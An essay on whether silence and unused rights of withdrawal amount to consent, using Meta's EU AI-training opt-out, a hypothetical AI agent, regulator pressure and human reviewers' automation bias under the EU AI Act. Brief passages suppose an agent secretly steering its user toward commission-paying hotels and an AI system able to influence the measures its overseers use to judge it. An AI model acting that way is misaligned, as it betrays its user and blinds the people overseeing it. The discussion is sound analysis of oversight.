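Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, accepted that silence can be real consent. In his example, a company chairman tells the board that its next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of the usual Thursday, and asks whether there are any objections. By staying silent, the members express consent as clearly as if they had shouted "aye". They give the chairman a new right to move the meeting and take on a duty to attend.

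Not objecting counts as consent only if all five conditions hold. The table applies them to Meta's 2025 notice and to an OpenAI agent that a subscriber leaves connected for a year. The second case is imaginary because OpenAI's agents are too new for anyone to have done that.

| Condition | Meta's notice | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| The person knows that her consent is in question | Not if she missed the notice, and doubtful if she read it | Yes on the day he connected it, not afterward |
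| She has a definite period for objecting and knows how | She knows how if she read the notice, but the period is open-ended | He can disconnect at any time, but nobody invites objections |
| She knows when it will be too late | Unclear, because the form stays open after training starts | No such moment exists |
| Objecting is reasonably easy | Yes, for most account holders | Yes, if he uses the right control |
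| Objecting would not cost her dearly | Yes, she keeps her account | Usually, though he loses the agent's help |

Meta does well on Simmons's conditions that objecting be reasonably easy and not bring severe consequences. These conditions rule out serious obstacles, such as a rule that board members could object only by doing a back handspring, or a chairman who had objectors imprisoned. A member who keeps quiet because he is nervous, or is afraid of losing his lift to the station, has still consented, so a slightly tedious form wouldn't disqualify Meta.

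The main problem is awareness, since most of the German Meta users in the 2025 survey couldn't remember the notice. Timing is a smaller problem. A user who took "at any time" to mean that she could safely wait would have been wrong about any posts Meta had already used.

Even a user who read the notice carefully may not have consented. The board members know that the chairman needs their agreement, but Meta claimed the right to train without its users' agreement. A user who believed that claim had no reason to think her silence gave the company permission.

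A looser definition from the philosopher Joseph Raz leads to the same result. According to *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, a set of notes on the dispute, Raz required a belief where Simmons required an intention. A person who consents must believe, among other things, that her act or omission will change another's "normative situation" (roughly, what that person may or must do). Someone who enters a park after reading its rules may meet this condition even if she intends only to take a walk. But a user who believes that Meta is already entitled to her posts doesn't believe that her silence changes what Meta may do.

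The subscriber's year of silence doesn't count as consent either, since nobody asked him a question to which silence would be an answer. But he had already given express consent when he connected his accounts, and that consent lasts until he withdraws it. One of Simmons's examples of consent is letting a friend handle one's financial affairs, and nobody expects the friend to ask for permission again every day.

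The scope of the subscriber's consent matters more than its age. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a voice actor who lets a company use her recordings for audiobooks. The resulting model could also make her voice endorse a politician or give financial advice, which she never agreed to. Similarly, if an update enabled the subscriber's agent to sign contracts, his earlier consent to sending messages and placing orders wouldn't cover that. The provider would need him to say yes again, and his silence after the update would be no better as consent than silence after Meta's notice.

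Express consent can also be defective. In an encyclopedia entry, *Forms and conditions* (1998), Simmons does not count agreement as valid consent if someone obtains it through undue influence or an unfair bargaining advantage. An employee who connects his work mail because his boss expects it may never have given valid consent, however long he leaves it connected.

### The case for not paying attention

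The best defense of unrevoked consent is Di Nucci's argument that a person consents if she had a real opportunity to dissent and did not, whether or not she approved or even formed an opinion. Banks, phone companies and social networks change their terms all the time, and anyone who read every change might have no time left to use the services, so it is reasonable to ignore most changes. Di Nucci compares this with a parent who is watching football and half hears a teenage daughter's plans for the evening. The parent has no opinion of the plans but would speak up on hearing something worrying, so saying nothing amounts to permission.

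Access to dissent is a fairly demanding condition. The person must be able to read, the institution must have made a reasonable effort to inform her, and she must have had enough time. Di Nucci imagines two women in Vienna who read on a Sunday evening that Austria has just introduced opt-out organ donation. Anna decides to remain a donor, Lena wants to find out more, and both die in a car crash the next morning. On his account, even Anna has not consented, because nobody had enough time to decide. The requirements for access can also vary with the situation, so a doctor planning serious treatment may have to do more than a government applying its laws.

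In *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, Cíbik (2022) treats tacit consent to government as the absence of active dissent, instead of inferring it from residence.

Di Nucci is right that a duty to read everything would be absurd, since a person would gain little from delegating routine actions to an agent if she had to approve each one. But the parent on the sofa can hear the conversation, while a user who never saw Meta's notice is more like a parent who is out of the house. Di Nucci would apparently still count that user as consenting if Meta had made a reasonable effort to reach her, whereas Simmons requires that she actually know.

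Di Nucci is willing to accept a few cases like Lena's in organ donation because the shortage of organs is a moral emergency. Saving lives may be a good reason for an opt-out system, but it doesn't show that Lena consented. Meta can't claim a comparable emergency, and more than a few people missed its notice.

He also argues that someone's silence shows how much a preference matters to her, since she didn't think it worth acting on. This holds only if she expects acting to achieve something. The woman in Lyon may not expect that, however much she cares about her photographs.

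In his most useful example, a plumber's customer doesn't know what the plumber is doing to the boiler but has agreed to whatever the repair normally involves. If the job becomes unusually complicated or expensive, the plumber is expected to ask again. Similarly, unrevoked consent can reasonably cover an AI agent reordering the usual groceries, but it doesn't cover a large new expense. It is also doubtful that someone who joined Instagram to share pictures with friends should have expected those pictures to become AI training material.

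### What European law requires

European law is stricter than Simmons or Di Nucci. Recital 32 of the GDPR, part of the introductory text that explains its articles, does not count "silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity" as consent. The EU Court of Justice took the same position in *Verbraucherzentrale v. Planet49* (2019).

Planet49, an online gaming company, ran a prize lottery in 2013. People who entered saw a box, already ticked, that allowed the company to set cookies and track their activity on advertisers' websites. They could untick the box. The text beside it said they could delete the cookies at any time, and a linked notice promised that they could revoke their consent at any time by letter or email. A German appeal court found nothing wrong with this, partly because users would realize that they could remove the tick.

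The EU court disagreed, because consent requires an active indication of a person's wishes. Nobody can tell whether someone who left the box ticked had read the text or even noticed the box. Pressing the button to enter the lottery didn't count as consent either, since consent must relate specifically to the use of data in question. The promise of revocation played no part in the court's reasoning, and a right to withdraw consent doesn't remove the need to obtain it first.

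Unlike a chairman who can look around the table, a website can't check that everyone is awake, which is a good reason for the law to require a click even if silence could in principle be consent. The EU Court of Justice also pointed out that the EU's cookie rules had once given people only a "right to refuse". Lawmakers replaced that in 2009 with a requirement that users consent.

Meta's AI training falls outside this rule because Meta relies on legitimate interests rather than consent. It must show that its interest is lawful and that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and it must weigh its interests against those of its users. A simple objection form can help its case by reducing the burden on people who mind.

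Silence doesn't satisfy any part of that test. Even if nobody had objected, Meta would still have to show that it needed the data and had struck a fair balance. A company that chooses this ground can't also present a low objection rate as proof that users agreed, because the ground doesn't require their agreement.

### Justifying power without consent

Moral philosophy also has alternatives to consent, such as fairness. Someone who joins a baseball game has to accept the umpire's decisions even if she never agreed to, and Simmons thinks Locke's travelers on the highway are really in this position, because they take the benefits of a state. Meta could similarly argue that people who enjoy a free service owe it something. But then the dispute is about whether their posts are a fair exchange for the service, and it makes no difference whether they objected.

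Theories of hypothetical consent justify an arrangement if reasonable people would accept it under fair conditions. A right to withdraw makes almost any arrangement easier to accept, because it limits the harm from a mistake. However, a reasonable person would first want to know how likely she was to notice a problem and work out how to withdraw. If most people overlook the right, it gives her little additional reason to accept the arrangement, and the fact that few people have used it doesn't strengthen that reason.

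The philosopher David Estlund has proposed a different idea, normative consent, in which refusing someone's authority has no effect if it would be wrong to refuse. After a plane crash, for example, a passenger who refuses a flight attendant's instructions to help the injured is still bound by them. This theory leaves little room for a right to withdraw, since withdrawing would be as wrong as refusing. Other philosophers have applied the idea to organ donation, where people may die if someone refuses. It would be much harder to argue that the woman in Lyon has a duty to supply Meta with captions, and by letting her object, Meta more or less concedes that she doesn't.

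Raz's "service conception" is about authorities that tell people what to do. Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that, on this view, an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people act on reasons they already have. They don't need to understand how it reaches its decisions, but they must be able to judge its record. This could justify the subscriber in following an agent that plans train journeys better than he does. His right to disconnect the agent lets him respond if its record gets worse, but only if he checks the record. The theory gives Meta little support, because Meta isn't directing the woman in Lyon to do anything.

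Only fiduciary accounts make revocability a requirement. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, holds power on behalf of someone else. In the version Rost describes, people need not have chosen the fiduciary, but it must act in their interest and the arrangement must remain revocable. An unused right to withdraw is not a problem on this account, because a loyal fiduciary may never give anyone a reason to use it. But the fiduciary's loyalty has to be shown separately. An agent that steered the subscriber toward hotels that paid its provider a commission would breach its duty even if he never noticed. Meta would struggle to qualify as a fiduciary, since it uses people's posts largely for its own purposes.

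Rost argues that revocability depends on those who can take power away understanding roughly as much as those who hold it. A central bank knows more about monetary policy than legislators do, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them, so if one check is weak, the others can compensate. An AI system far more capable than its overseers would weaken all these checks together, because each depends on the overseers being able to judge the system's performance. The system might even influence the measures they use to judge it. They would still have the formal power to override it, but they would be unable to use that power well. Rost concludes that this problem does the most damage to the fiduciary account, which is otherwise the most favorable to giving an AI system authority.

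His main case is an imaginary superintelligence with a role in government. The subscriber is in a much better position than the people such a system would help govern. He can see whether he got a hotel room, and he can disconnect an agent without understanding how it works. He is less able to tell whether a better room was available, or whether the agent had a bad reason for passing it over. A wide gap in ability can therefore leave him able to stop the agent but without grounds for deciding when to. If so, his silence would count for less as consent as agents improved, unless his means of checking them also improved.

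### People who never used the system

For Simmons, consent gives another person a right to act where normally only the consenting person may. The subscriber can therefore let an agent into his mailbox, but he can't consent for the colleagues who write to him. If one of them tells him about her illness and the agent's provider keeps the message, his consent doesn't settle whether she has been wronged.

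Adding more satisfied users doesn't help. Early consent theorists faced a similar problem, because if a government needs the consent of everyone it rules, a single refusal makes it illegitimate. Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau allowed a majority to bind the rest in choosing a government, but that is hard to reconcile with the principle that only a person's own consent can bind her. Simmons mentions that a government could be legitimate toward some citizens and not others, a solution that, as far as he knew, none of them had tried. This works well for AI agents. The subscriber's agent may have full authority to rearrange his calendar but no authority to disclose his colleague's illness.

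Some systems depend heavily on people who never signed up. Pistilli and Trevelin describe how Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from the internet, without telling the people in them, to build a face-recognition tool that became widely used in law enforcement. Even if all its customers had been free to cancel, that would not have given the company permission from anyone in the photographs.

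Even so, not everything that affects other people requires their consent. Di Nucci points out that pedestrians don't need his approval to walk past his flat, because they have a right to be there. A colleague has no veto over the subscriber's use of an agent to schedule his own day, but she has a much stronger claim over her medical news or a photograph of her face. Other effects fall between these, such as lost work or agents booking every table at a restaurant before anyone else can. No individual's consent could settle those, and a fair decision about them would have to give people without agents a say.

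## Can a right that almost nobody uses still restrain a provider?

A right to withdraw could protect people even if hardly anyone used it and silence never counted as consent. A company that expects to lose customers over a bad change may decide against the change, and then nobody has a reason to leave. This is the strongest defense of unused rights, because it explains why people rarely using a right may be a sign that it works.

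### Power that works without use

The political scientist Carl Friedrich described this mechanism in the 1930s and called it the rule of anticipated reactions. If an official expects parliament to reject a proposal, he doesn't make it. Parliament then influences policy without holding a vote, and voting records don't show that influence.

However, a powerless parliament may also never vote against officials, because it never notices what they do. A defender of unused rights therefore needs evidence other than the lack of use, such as a plan that a company dropped because it expected trouble.

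*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) defended the US Congress in a similar way against the charge that it neglected to supervise federal agencies. In what the paper calls "police patrol" oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions and complain to the courts or to Congress. Legislators tend to prefer fire alarms because other people do most of the monitoring and Congress spends time only on problems that bother somebody. A year with few complaints can then be a sign that the system is working, but only if someone is able to see problems and someone with power responds to complaints.

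The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that control matters whether or not anyone exercises it. As Rost explains, Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with a person arbitrarily. A servant with a kind master is unfree because the master could turn cruel. In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit compares this to a rider who gives a horse free rein. The horse goes where it likes, but the rider can take up the reins at any moment.

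Users can control an AI provider without constantly correcting it, as long as they are able to. By the same reasoning, a provider that can rewrite its terms at will has power over its users even in years when it changes nothing.

Pettit's demanding standard requires that people have effective means of contesting a power and directing it. According to the newsletter Data Phoenix, Meta's objection form in 2024 let Meta decide whether to honor an objection. A user who relied only on the company's promise to honor every objection therefore depended on its goodwill.

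### When the threat of leaving is large enough

An unused right can deter a company from a harmful change under five conditions:

- Someone can detect the harm.
- That person can act at a tolerable cost.
- Enough other people would do the same.
- The company expects them to.
- The company can't simply make leaving harder.

Suppose a service has 100 million users, each worth €20 a year, and is considering a change that would bring in an extra €50 million a year. If the change makes 0.1% of users leave, the company loses 100,000 of them and €2 million a year. It still comes out €48 million ahead. The share of users who must leave to wipe out the gain is:

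gain / (number of users × value per user) = €50 million / €2 billion = 2.5%

So 2.5 million people would have to leave. Many more would have to want to leave, because most people who want out of an arrangement don't act on it. The share who must want to leave is 2.5% divided by the probability that someone who wants to leave does so.

| Chance that an unwilling user leaves | Share of users who must want out |
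|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 2.5% | 100% |
| 2% | No share is large enough |

In the last row, the company could profit from the change even if every user hated it, so it matters whether the company can make leaving harder. An AI agent that has spent two years learning its user's habits is harder to replace than a new one. If that difficulty halves the chance that an unwilling user leaves, it takes twice as many unwilling users to deter the company.

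The example may understate the threat in other respects. If the €50 million is a single payment and users who leave stay away for ten years, each departure costs €200, so 0.25% would be enough. Some people take their friends with them, and bad publicity puts off new customers. A cautious company that couldn't predict the reaction might also abandon a change that few people would have left over. However, it could test the reaction in one small country first.

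Objecting to AI training puts much less pressure on a company than leaving does. If the woman in Lyon objects, she still uses Instagram, and Meta still earns money from showing her advertisements. Suppose the €50 million came from training on users' posts, with each user's posts contributing equally. The company would keep €45 million if 10% of users objected, and €25 million if half did. Objections would cause a loss only if so many people objected that the earnings from the remaining data no longer covered the fixed costs of training.

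A remark by Max Schrems, who leads noyb, suggests that even mass objections would do little to restrain Meta. According to The Brussels Times' *Meta served with 'cease and desist' notice for using Europeans' data*, he said in May 2025 that agreement from 10% of Meta's estimated 400 million European users would be "clearly sufficient" for learning European languages. He was arguing that Meta could ask for consent and still get enough data. But if he is right, Meta would also have enough data if up to 90% of those users objected. The 10% is a campaigner's estimate, though, and Meta may want the data for more than learning languages.

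### Can a careful minority protect everyone?

Schwartz and Wilde (1979), in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information*, argued that markets can produce fair terms even if many customers never compare them. If sellers can't tell careful shoppers from careless ones, and enough careful shoppers would go to a competitor, sellers profit by offering good terms to everybody. In the example above, at least 2.5% of users would have to be careful and ready to leave.

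In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tested whether such a minority exists by tracking the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those read at most a small part. If 0.2% of users in the example read the terms and all of them left, the company would lose €4 million, far less than the €50 million it stood to gain.

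This finding doesn't refute Schwartz and Wilde, who said only what would happen if enough people compared terms. Shoppers can also learn about bad terms from reviews or the news without opening the agreement. Meta put its new terms for business accounts on hold in the fall of 2026 after public protests. A few readers with a large audience can apparently have as much effect as several percent of customers reading the terms on their own.

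The theory is also hard to apply to opt-outs because careful shoppers protect careless ones only when the seller has to offer both the same terms. An objection form lets Meta make an exception for people who object and continue as before with everyone else. The easier the form is to use, the fewer dissatisfied users are left to demand a better default. The economist Albert Hirschman similarly argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that if the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, public schools lose the people most likely to push for improvement.

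### How Meta's training stopped and restarted

Meta's AI training in Europe is a useful test because individual objections, organized complaints and regulatory pressure all came within a few weeks of each other. The main regulator was Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which supervises Meta because its EU headquarters are in Dublin. Meta told the DPC about its plans in March 2024, according to the DPC's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), and the DPC raised several concerns. Meta says that from May 22 it sent more than two billion notifications and emails with a link to the objection form.

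On June 6, noyb filed complaints in 11 countries. Eight days later, the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024) welcomed Meta's decision to pause its AI plans in Europe and attributed it to "intensive engagement" with the company. AFP's report in Philstar, *Meta pauses AI plans in Europe after privacy complaints* (2024), put more emphasis on noyb. Both explanations are plausible. The DPC had been questioning Meta before noyb complained, and the complaints made it harder for the DPC or Meta to leave the matter unresolved.

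Individual objections are the least likely cause of the pause. Each one affected a single person's data, and the Data Protection Commission's statements about the pause don't mention how many people had objected. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the pause as one that the regulator requested and Meta agreed to. A large number of objections might have worried Meta privately, but there is no public evidence that it received that many.

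The pause also helped Meta avoid an early ruling. In Austria, noyb had asked for an urgency procedure, which could have led to a quick order against the training. noyb's *C081-06 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* records that the regulator refused in August 2024, partly because Meta had already stopped and partly because individuals have no right to demand such a procedure. Individuals can still complain, which McCubbins and Schwartz would call setting off an alarm, but they can't require the regulator to treat the complaint as urgent.

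In September 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for an opinion on AI models, which the EDPB published that December. When Meta announced in April 2025 that it would resume AI training, it said regulators had "affirmed" that its original approach was legal, according to *Meta is once again playing with fire in Europe* (2025), an Associated Press story in Fortune. The DPC describes the opinion more modestly, as general criteria for regulators to apply.

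Meta did change its plans. It gave users longer notice and an easier form, and added filters and steps to remove identifying details from the data. In *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, an article sympathetic to Meta, Barczentewicz points out that the company's unconditional opt-out goes further than Article 21 requires and follows a suggestion by the EDPB. Meta therefore offers individuals this right partly because of institutional pressure.

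Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organization, sought an injunction to stop the restart, but the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused it on May 23, 2025, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Training began four days later. The court accepted Meta's reliance on legitimate interests, but the law firm Freshfields (2025) notes that the court applied the standards of injunction proceedings, which are quicker and less thorough than a full trial.

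Freshfields also presents the ruling as consistent with the assessment by Ireland's Data Protection Commission. That is too generous to Meta, because the regulator says it "has not approved or found compliant" the company's use of personal data for training. It required Meta to report on how well its safeguards work. In May 2025 the regulator expected that report in October, but according to its later annual report, Meta's report is due once the company has completed a training run with European data.

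The complaints haven't produced a ban. noyb's log of its Irish case lists a DPC decision on March 16, 2026, with the outcome "Lost".

Organized action delayed Meta's training by about a year and improved the terms on which it went ahead, but Meta still did not have to ask for consent. For a company racing its competitors, a year's delay probably hurt more than any realistic number of objections would have. The complainants, noyb's lawyers and the staff of a few regulators caused the delay, and they were very few compared with the hundreds of millions of people who could have objected.

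### Plans dropped before launch

The best evidence of anticipated reactions comes from plans that companies changed before carrying them out. LinkedIn told the DPC in March 2025 that it intended to start training on European members' data that November. After the regulator raised concerns, LinkedIn reduced the types of data it would use, shortened the period they came from, strengthened its protections for users under 18, and added filters for sensitive material such as posts in trade union groups. These changes came out of talks with the regulator before training began, so members' objections probably had little to do with them.

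On December 4, 2026, the Data Protection Commission reported in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that several technology companies had planned to train models on private messages they obtained through AI agents and similar tools. After the regulator told them this would break the law, they promised not to. The DPC did not name the companies, so outsiders can't easily check whether they keep their word.

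That promise matters most to people like the subscriber's colleagues, who have no agent to disconnect and couldn't rely on him to object on their behalf.

In both examples, companies gave up data they had wanted to use, apparently without a formal order. They seem to have feared the regulator more than their users. The oversight was also closer to a police patrol, where the regulator looks for problems itself, than a fire alarm, where it responds to complaints. The Data Protection Commission counted 352 supervisory contacts with multinational technology companies in 2025, 200 of which it had initiated. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary system that aims to influence products before companies launch them.

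### How credible is the regulator's threat?

A single complaint can have large consequences. In 2018, a user complained that Facebook hadn't given him access to his data in Hive, its data warehouse, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta’s challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026). The draft decision by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) proposed fines of up to €430 million and an order covering Meta's general practices on access to data. Meta challenged the draft in court and lost in May 2026. The judge held that an inquiry into one person's complaint may lead to "system-wide corrective measures", according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses High Court challenge to possible €430m fine* (2026).

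Complaints can also take little effort to produce. In a dispute over cookie banners, noyb used software to find suspect websites and generate hundreds of standardized complaints. Belgium's regulator dismissed one of them, but the EDPB overturned the decision, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *McCann FitzGerald warns on cookies ruling* (2026).

But enforcement is slow and often incomplete. Eight years after the Hive complaint, the case had only reached a draft decision. Business Recorder, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the DPC had collected €17.5 million of the more than €4 billion it had fined large technology companies since 2020, or about 0.4%, because companies challenged nearly all its decisions in court. In March 2026, a court in Rome annulled a €15 million fine that Italy's regulator had imposed on OpenAI, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and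 GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

A fine that a company may pay in ten years, if ever, is easier to risk than one due next month. In September 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Meta, LinkedIn Capitalize on Legal Window to Mine EU User Data* (2025) described companies as "emboldened" to train on Europeans' data. However, the regulators' influence over LinkedIn and private messages suggests that unpaid fines haven't removed the threat of enforcement, perhaps because an order to stop or delay a product hurts a company sooner than a fine.

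The threat also depends on what the law prohibits. The change to the GDPR that EU governments backed in October 2026 would, in noyb's reading, presume that companies have an overriding legitimate interest in using personal data for AI, even data about people who were never their customers. People could then still file as many complaints like those of 2024, but companies would have less reason to fear them because the complaints would lose much of their legal basis.

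### Which unused rights restrain a company?

How much an unused right restrains a company depends largely on how much a single use would harm the company and whether anyone would notice a reason to use the right.

| Right | Cost to the company of one use | Would anyone notice a reason to use it? | Likely restraint if few people use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objecting to AI training | One person's future data | Many people miss the notice | Very little |
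| Closing an account | One user's revenue | Yes, if the change is visible or in the news | Some, if leaving is easy and a good alternative exists |
| Disconnecting an AI agent | One user's activity, and perhaps a subscription | Yes for a wrong order, rarely for hidden copying | Some, mainly against visible mistakes |
| Complaining to a regulator | Possibly an order or a fine covering all users | Groups such as noyb look for violations | Considerable, if the regulator acts and the law supports it |

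These are judgments based mostly on a few European cases. A small company that depends on a dozen large customers would fear cancellation much more than Meta does, because losing one of them could wipe out its profit.

The woman in Lyon benefits from this kind of restraint even if she has never heard of noyb. But she can't decide which cases noyb brings or what the regulator demands. By Pettit's standard, this restraint gives her some security against Meta but only a small share of control over it. She would have more control if she could also contest the regulator's decisions, and if Irish and European voters could change the law behind them.

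A company that says its users' rights restrain it should be able to name something it gave up because of them. Meta can point to a year's delay and a better objection form, but complaints and regulators were the main reason for both. To show that the form itself restrains it, Meta would have to publish how many people objected and what it changed as a result.

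## What does a low override rate say about human reviewers of AI?

If a bank employee who checks automated credit decisions hardly ever changes one, her employer may conclude that the system is good. She has several advantages over a user with a right to withdraw. The software shows her each case and waits for an answer, but nobody asks the user every morning whether his agent should still have access to his mail. Her employer trains her, pays her for her time and gives her the applicant's file. She also has a duty to read that file before approving it, whereas a user wrongs nobody by ignoring a notice.

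When a bank's human reviewer approves an AI's decision, she performs an act for which the bank can hold her responsible, so her approval means more than a user's silence. But it is evidence that the decision was right only if she would probably have noticed a wrong one.

Reviewers are much easier to test than users. Someone can check a credit decision against the file and find that the employee approved a mistake, but no expert can show that the woman in Lyon is wrong about whether she wants Meta to use her photographs.

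### Twenty overrides in a thousand

Suppose the bank's system makes 1,000 credit decisions and 5% of them are wrong. If the reviewer catches 40% of the wrong ones, she overrules 20 decisions, or 2% of the total, and lets 30, or 3%, through. Very different systems and reviewers could produce the same 20 overrides:

| | Wrong decisions by the system | Wrong ones she overrules | Right ones she overrules | Wrong decisions after review |
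|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent system, attentive reviewer | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| The example above | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Poor system, inattentive reviewer | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| Reviewer with poor judgment | 50 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

In the last row the review achieves nothing, because she corrects ten decisions and spoils ten others. In general:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Here *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrules (the catch rate), and *f* is the share of right outputs that she overrules. The bank's records show only the total override rate.

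To measure *c*, the bank can slip decisions it knows to be wrong into her normal work and count how many she overrules. If she catches 40 out of 100, her catch rate is about 40%. If all 20 of her overrides in 1,000 real cases were justified, those cases included about 20 / 0.4 = 50 wrong decisions. With only 100 tests, though, her true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 30% to 50%, which would put the number of wrong decisions between 40 and 67.

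The inserted errors have to resemble real ones. A reviewer who spots a loan approved for a two-year-old may still miss an income figure that belongs to another applicant. She shouldn't know which files are tests, and the tests should be rare enough that she doesn't become unusually alert. Someone has to remove the false decisions before an applicant gets a letter. The bank also needs to review a sample of her overrides to check that they are justified.

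### What happens when the machine is wrong

In some experiments with deliberate AI errors, human reviewers caught very few of them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes one in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms using AI suggestions, 12 out of 40 of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

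This is a strong example of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. But some of it may be deference to advice of any kind. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, humans wrote all the advice, and the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had.

Asking reviewers to form their own judgment first doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, medical experts made an initial estimate before they saw the AI's. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38. The rate of automation bias was therefore about 7% (38 out of 560). It seems mild next to the mammogram results partly because the 560 include cases in which the AI was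 right, so there was no bad advice to follow. Time pressure didn't make these errors more common, though it seemed to make them larger.

Extra effort can deter reviewers from objecting, as it can deter users. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 Americans checked suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions than those who didn't. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors, so two banks with identical software and procedures could have different catch rates because they hired different people.

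Other research is more favorable to reviewers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, while all four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that suited their work. The survey suggests that many participants in the other experiments had no incentive to check. That may be part of the explanation, but the radiologists were experts doing a familiar task, and the bonus in the emissions experiment didn't reliably help.

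Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. In the formula, this raises *f* and therefore the override rate, which makes the reviewer look vigilant. The experiment didn't test the other form of automation bias, in which people miss a problem because the machine fails to flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, and this probably explains much of the disagreement.

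### A glitch at a child welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced something close to an inserted-error test in a real workplace. Workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began receiving a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. If the model scored a child's risk of having to leave home at 18 or higher, the software marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

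Some of the database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score on the screen was wrong, even when dropping the case required a supervisor's approval.

Nobody designed these errors to be easy or hard to spot, which makes them more realistic than most test cases, but many were small. The recalculated score is only a prediction, so a worker who departed from a wrong score didn't necessarily make the right decision about the child. Even so, the workers clearly weren't rubber-stamping. They had the details of the call and the family's records as well as the score, and they had done the job before without the tool. The bank's reviewer may be in a weaker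 position if she has only seen applications with the machine's answer attached.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, as well as AI in some regulated products. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a form that enables the people overseeing them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

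- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two qualified people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

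These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until it had confirmed that technical standards were available. Parliament and the member governments insisted on fixed dates instead, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas (2026). In July 2026, the European Union adopted amendments that kept the wording of Article 14 but delayed its start to December 2, 2027, for the listed fields and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

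Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private bank that buys a credit system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could avoid Article 14 indefinitely.

The article sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't mention how often people should override a system. It requires that reviewers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but not that they resist it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that because the law places this duty on providers, it doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the bank decides how much time its reviewer gets for each file.

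### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world. Of these, twenty restricted decisions that a machine makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasized that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for human involvement to be "meaningful".

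Green argues that all three approaches assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, an ability they mostly lack. Governments adopt algorithms because they expect better predictions than officials make, and then ask the same officials to catch the mistakes. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Explaining how an algorithm reached its answer can even make people trust wrong answers more.

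Under some of the guidance Green reviewed, regulators should treat decisions as fully automated if officials rarely override the algorithm. This would catch some rubber-stamping, but it would also count against the attentive reviewer in the first row of the table, who could satisfy the regulator by overruling a few correct decisions. Frequent overrides can also do harm. Green cites evidence that American judges often override an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, and that they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

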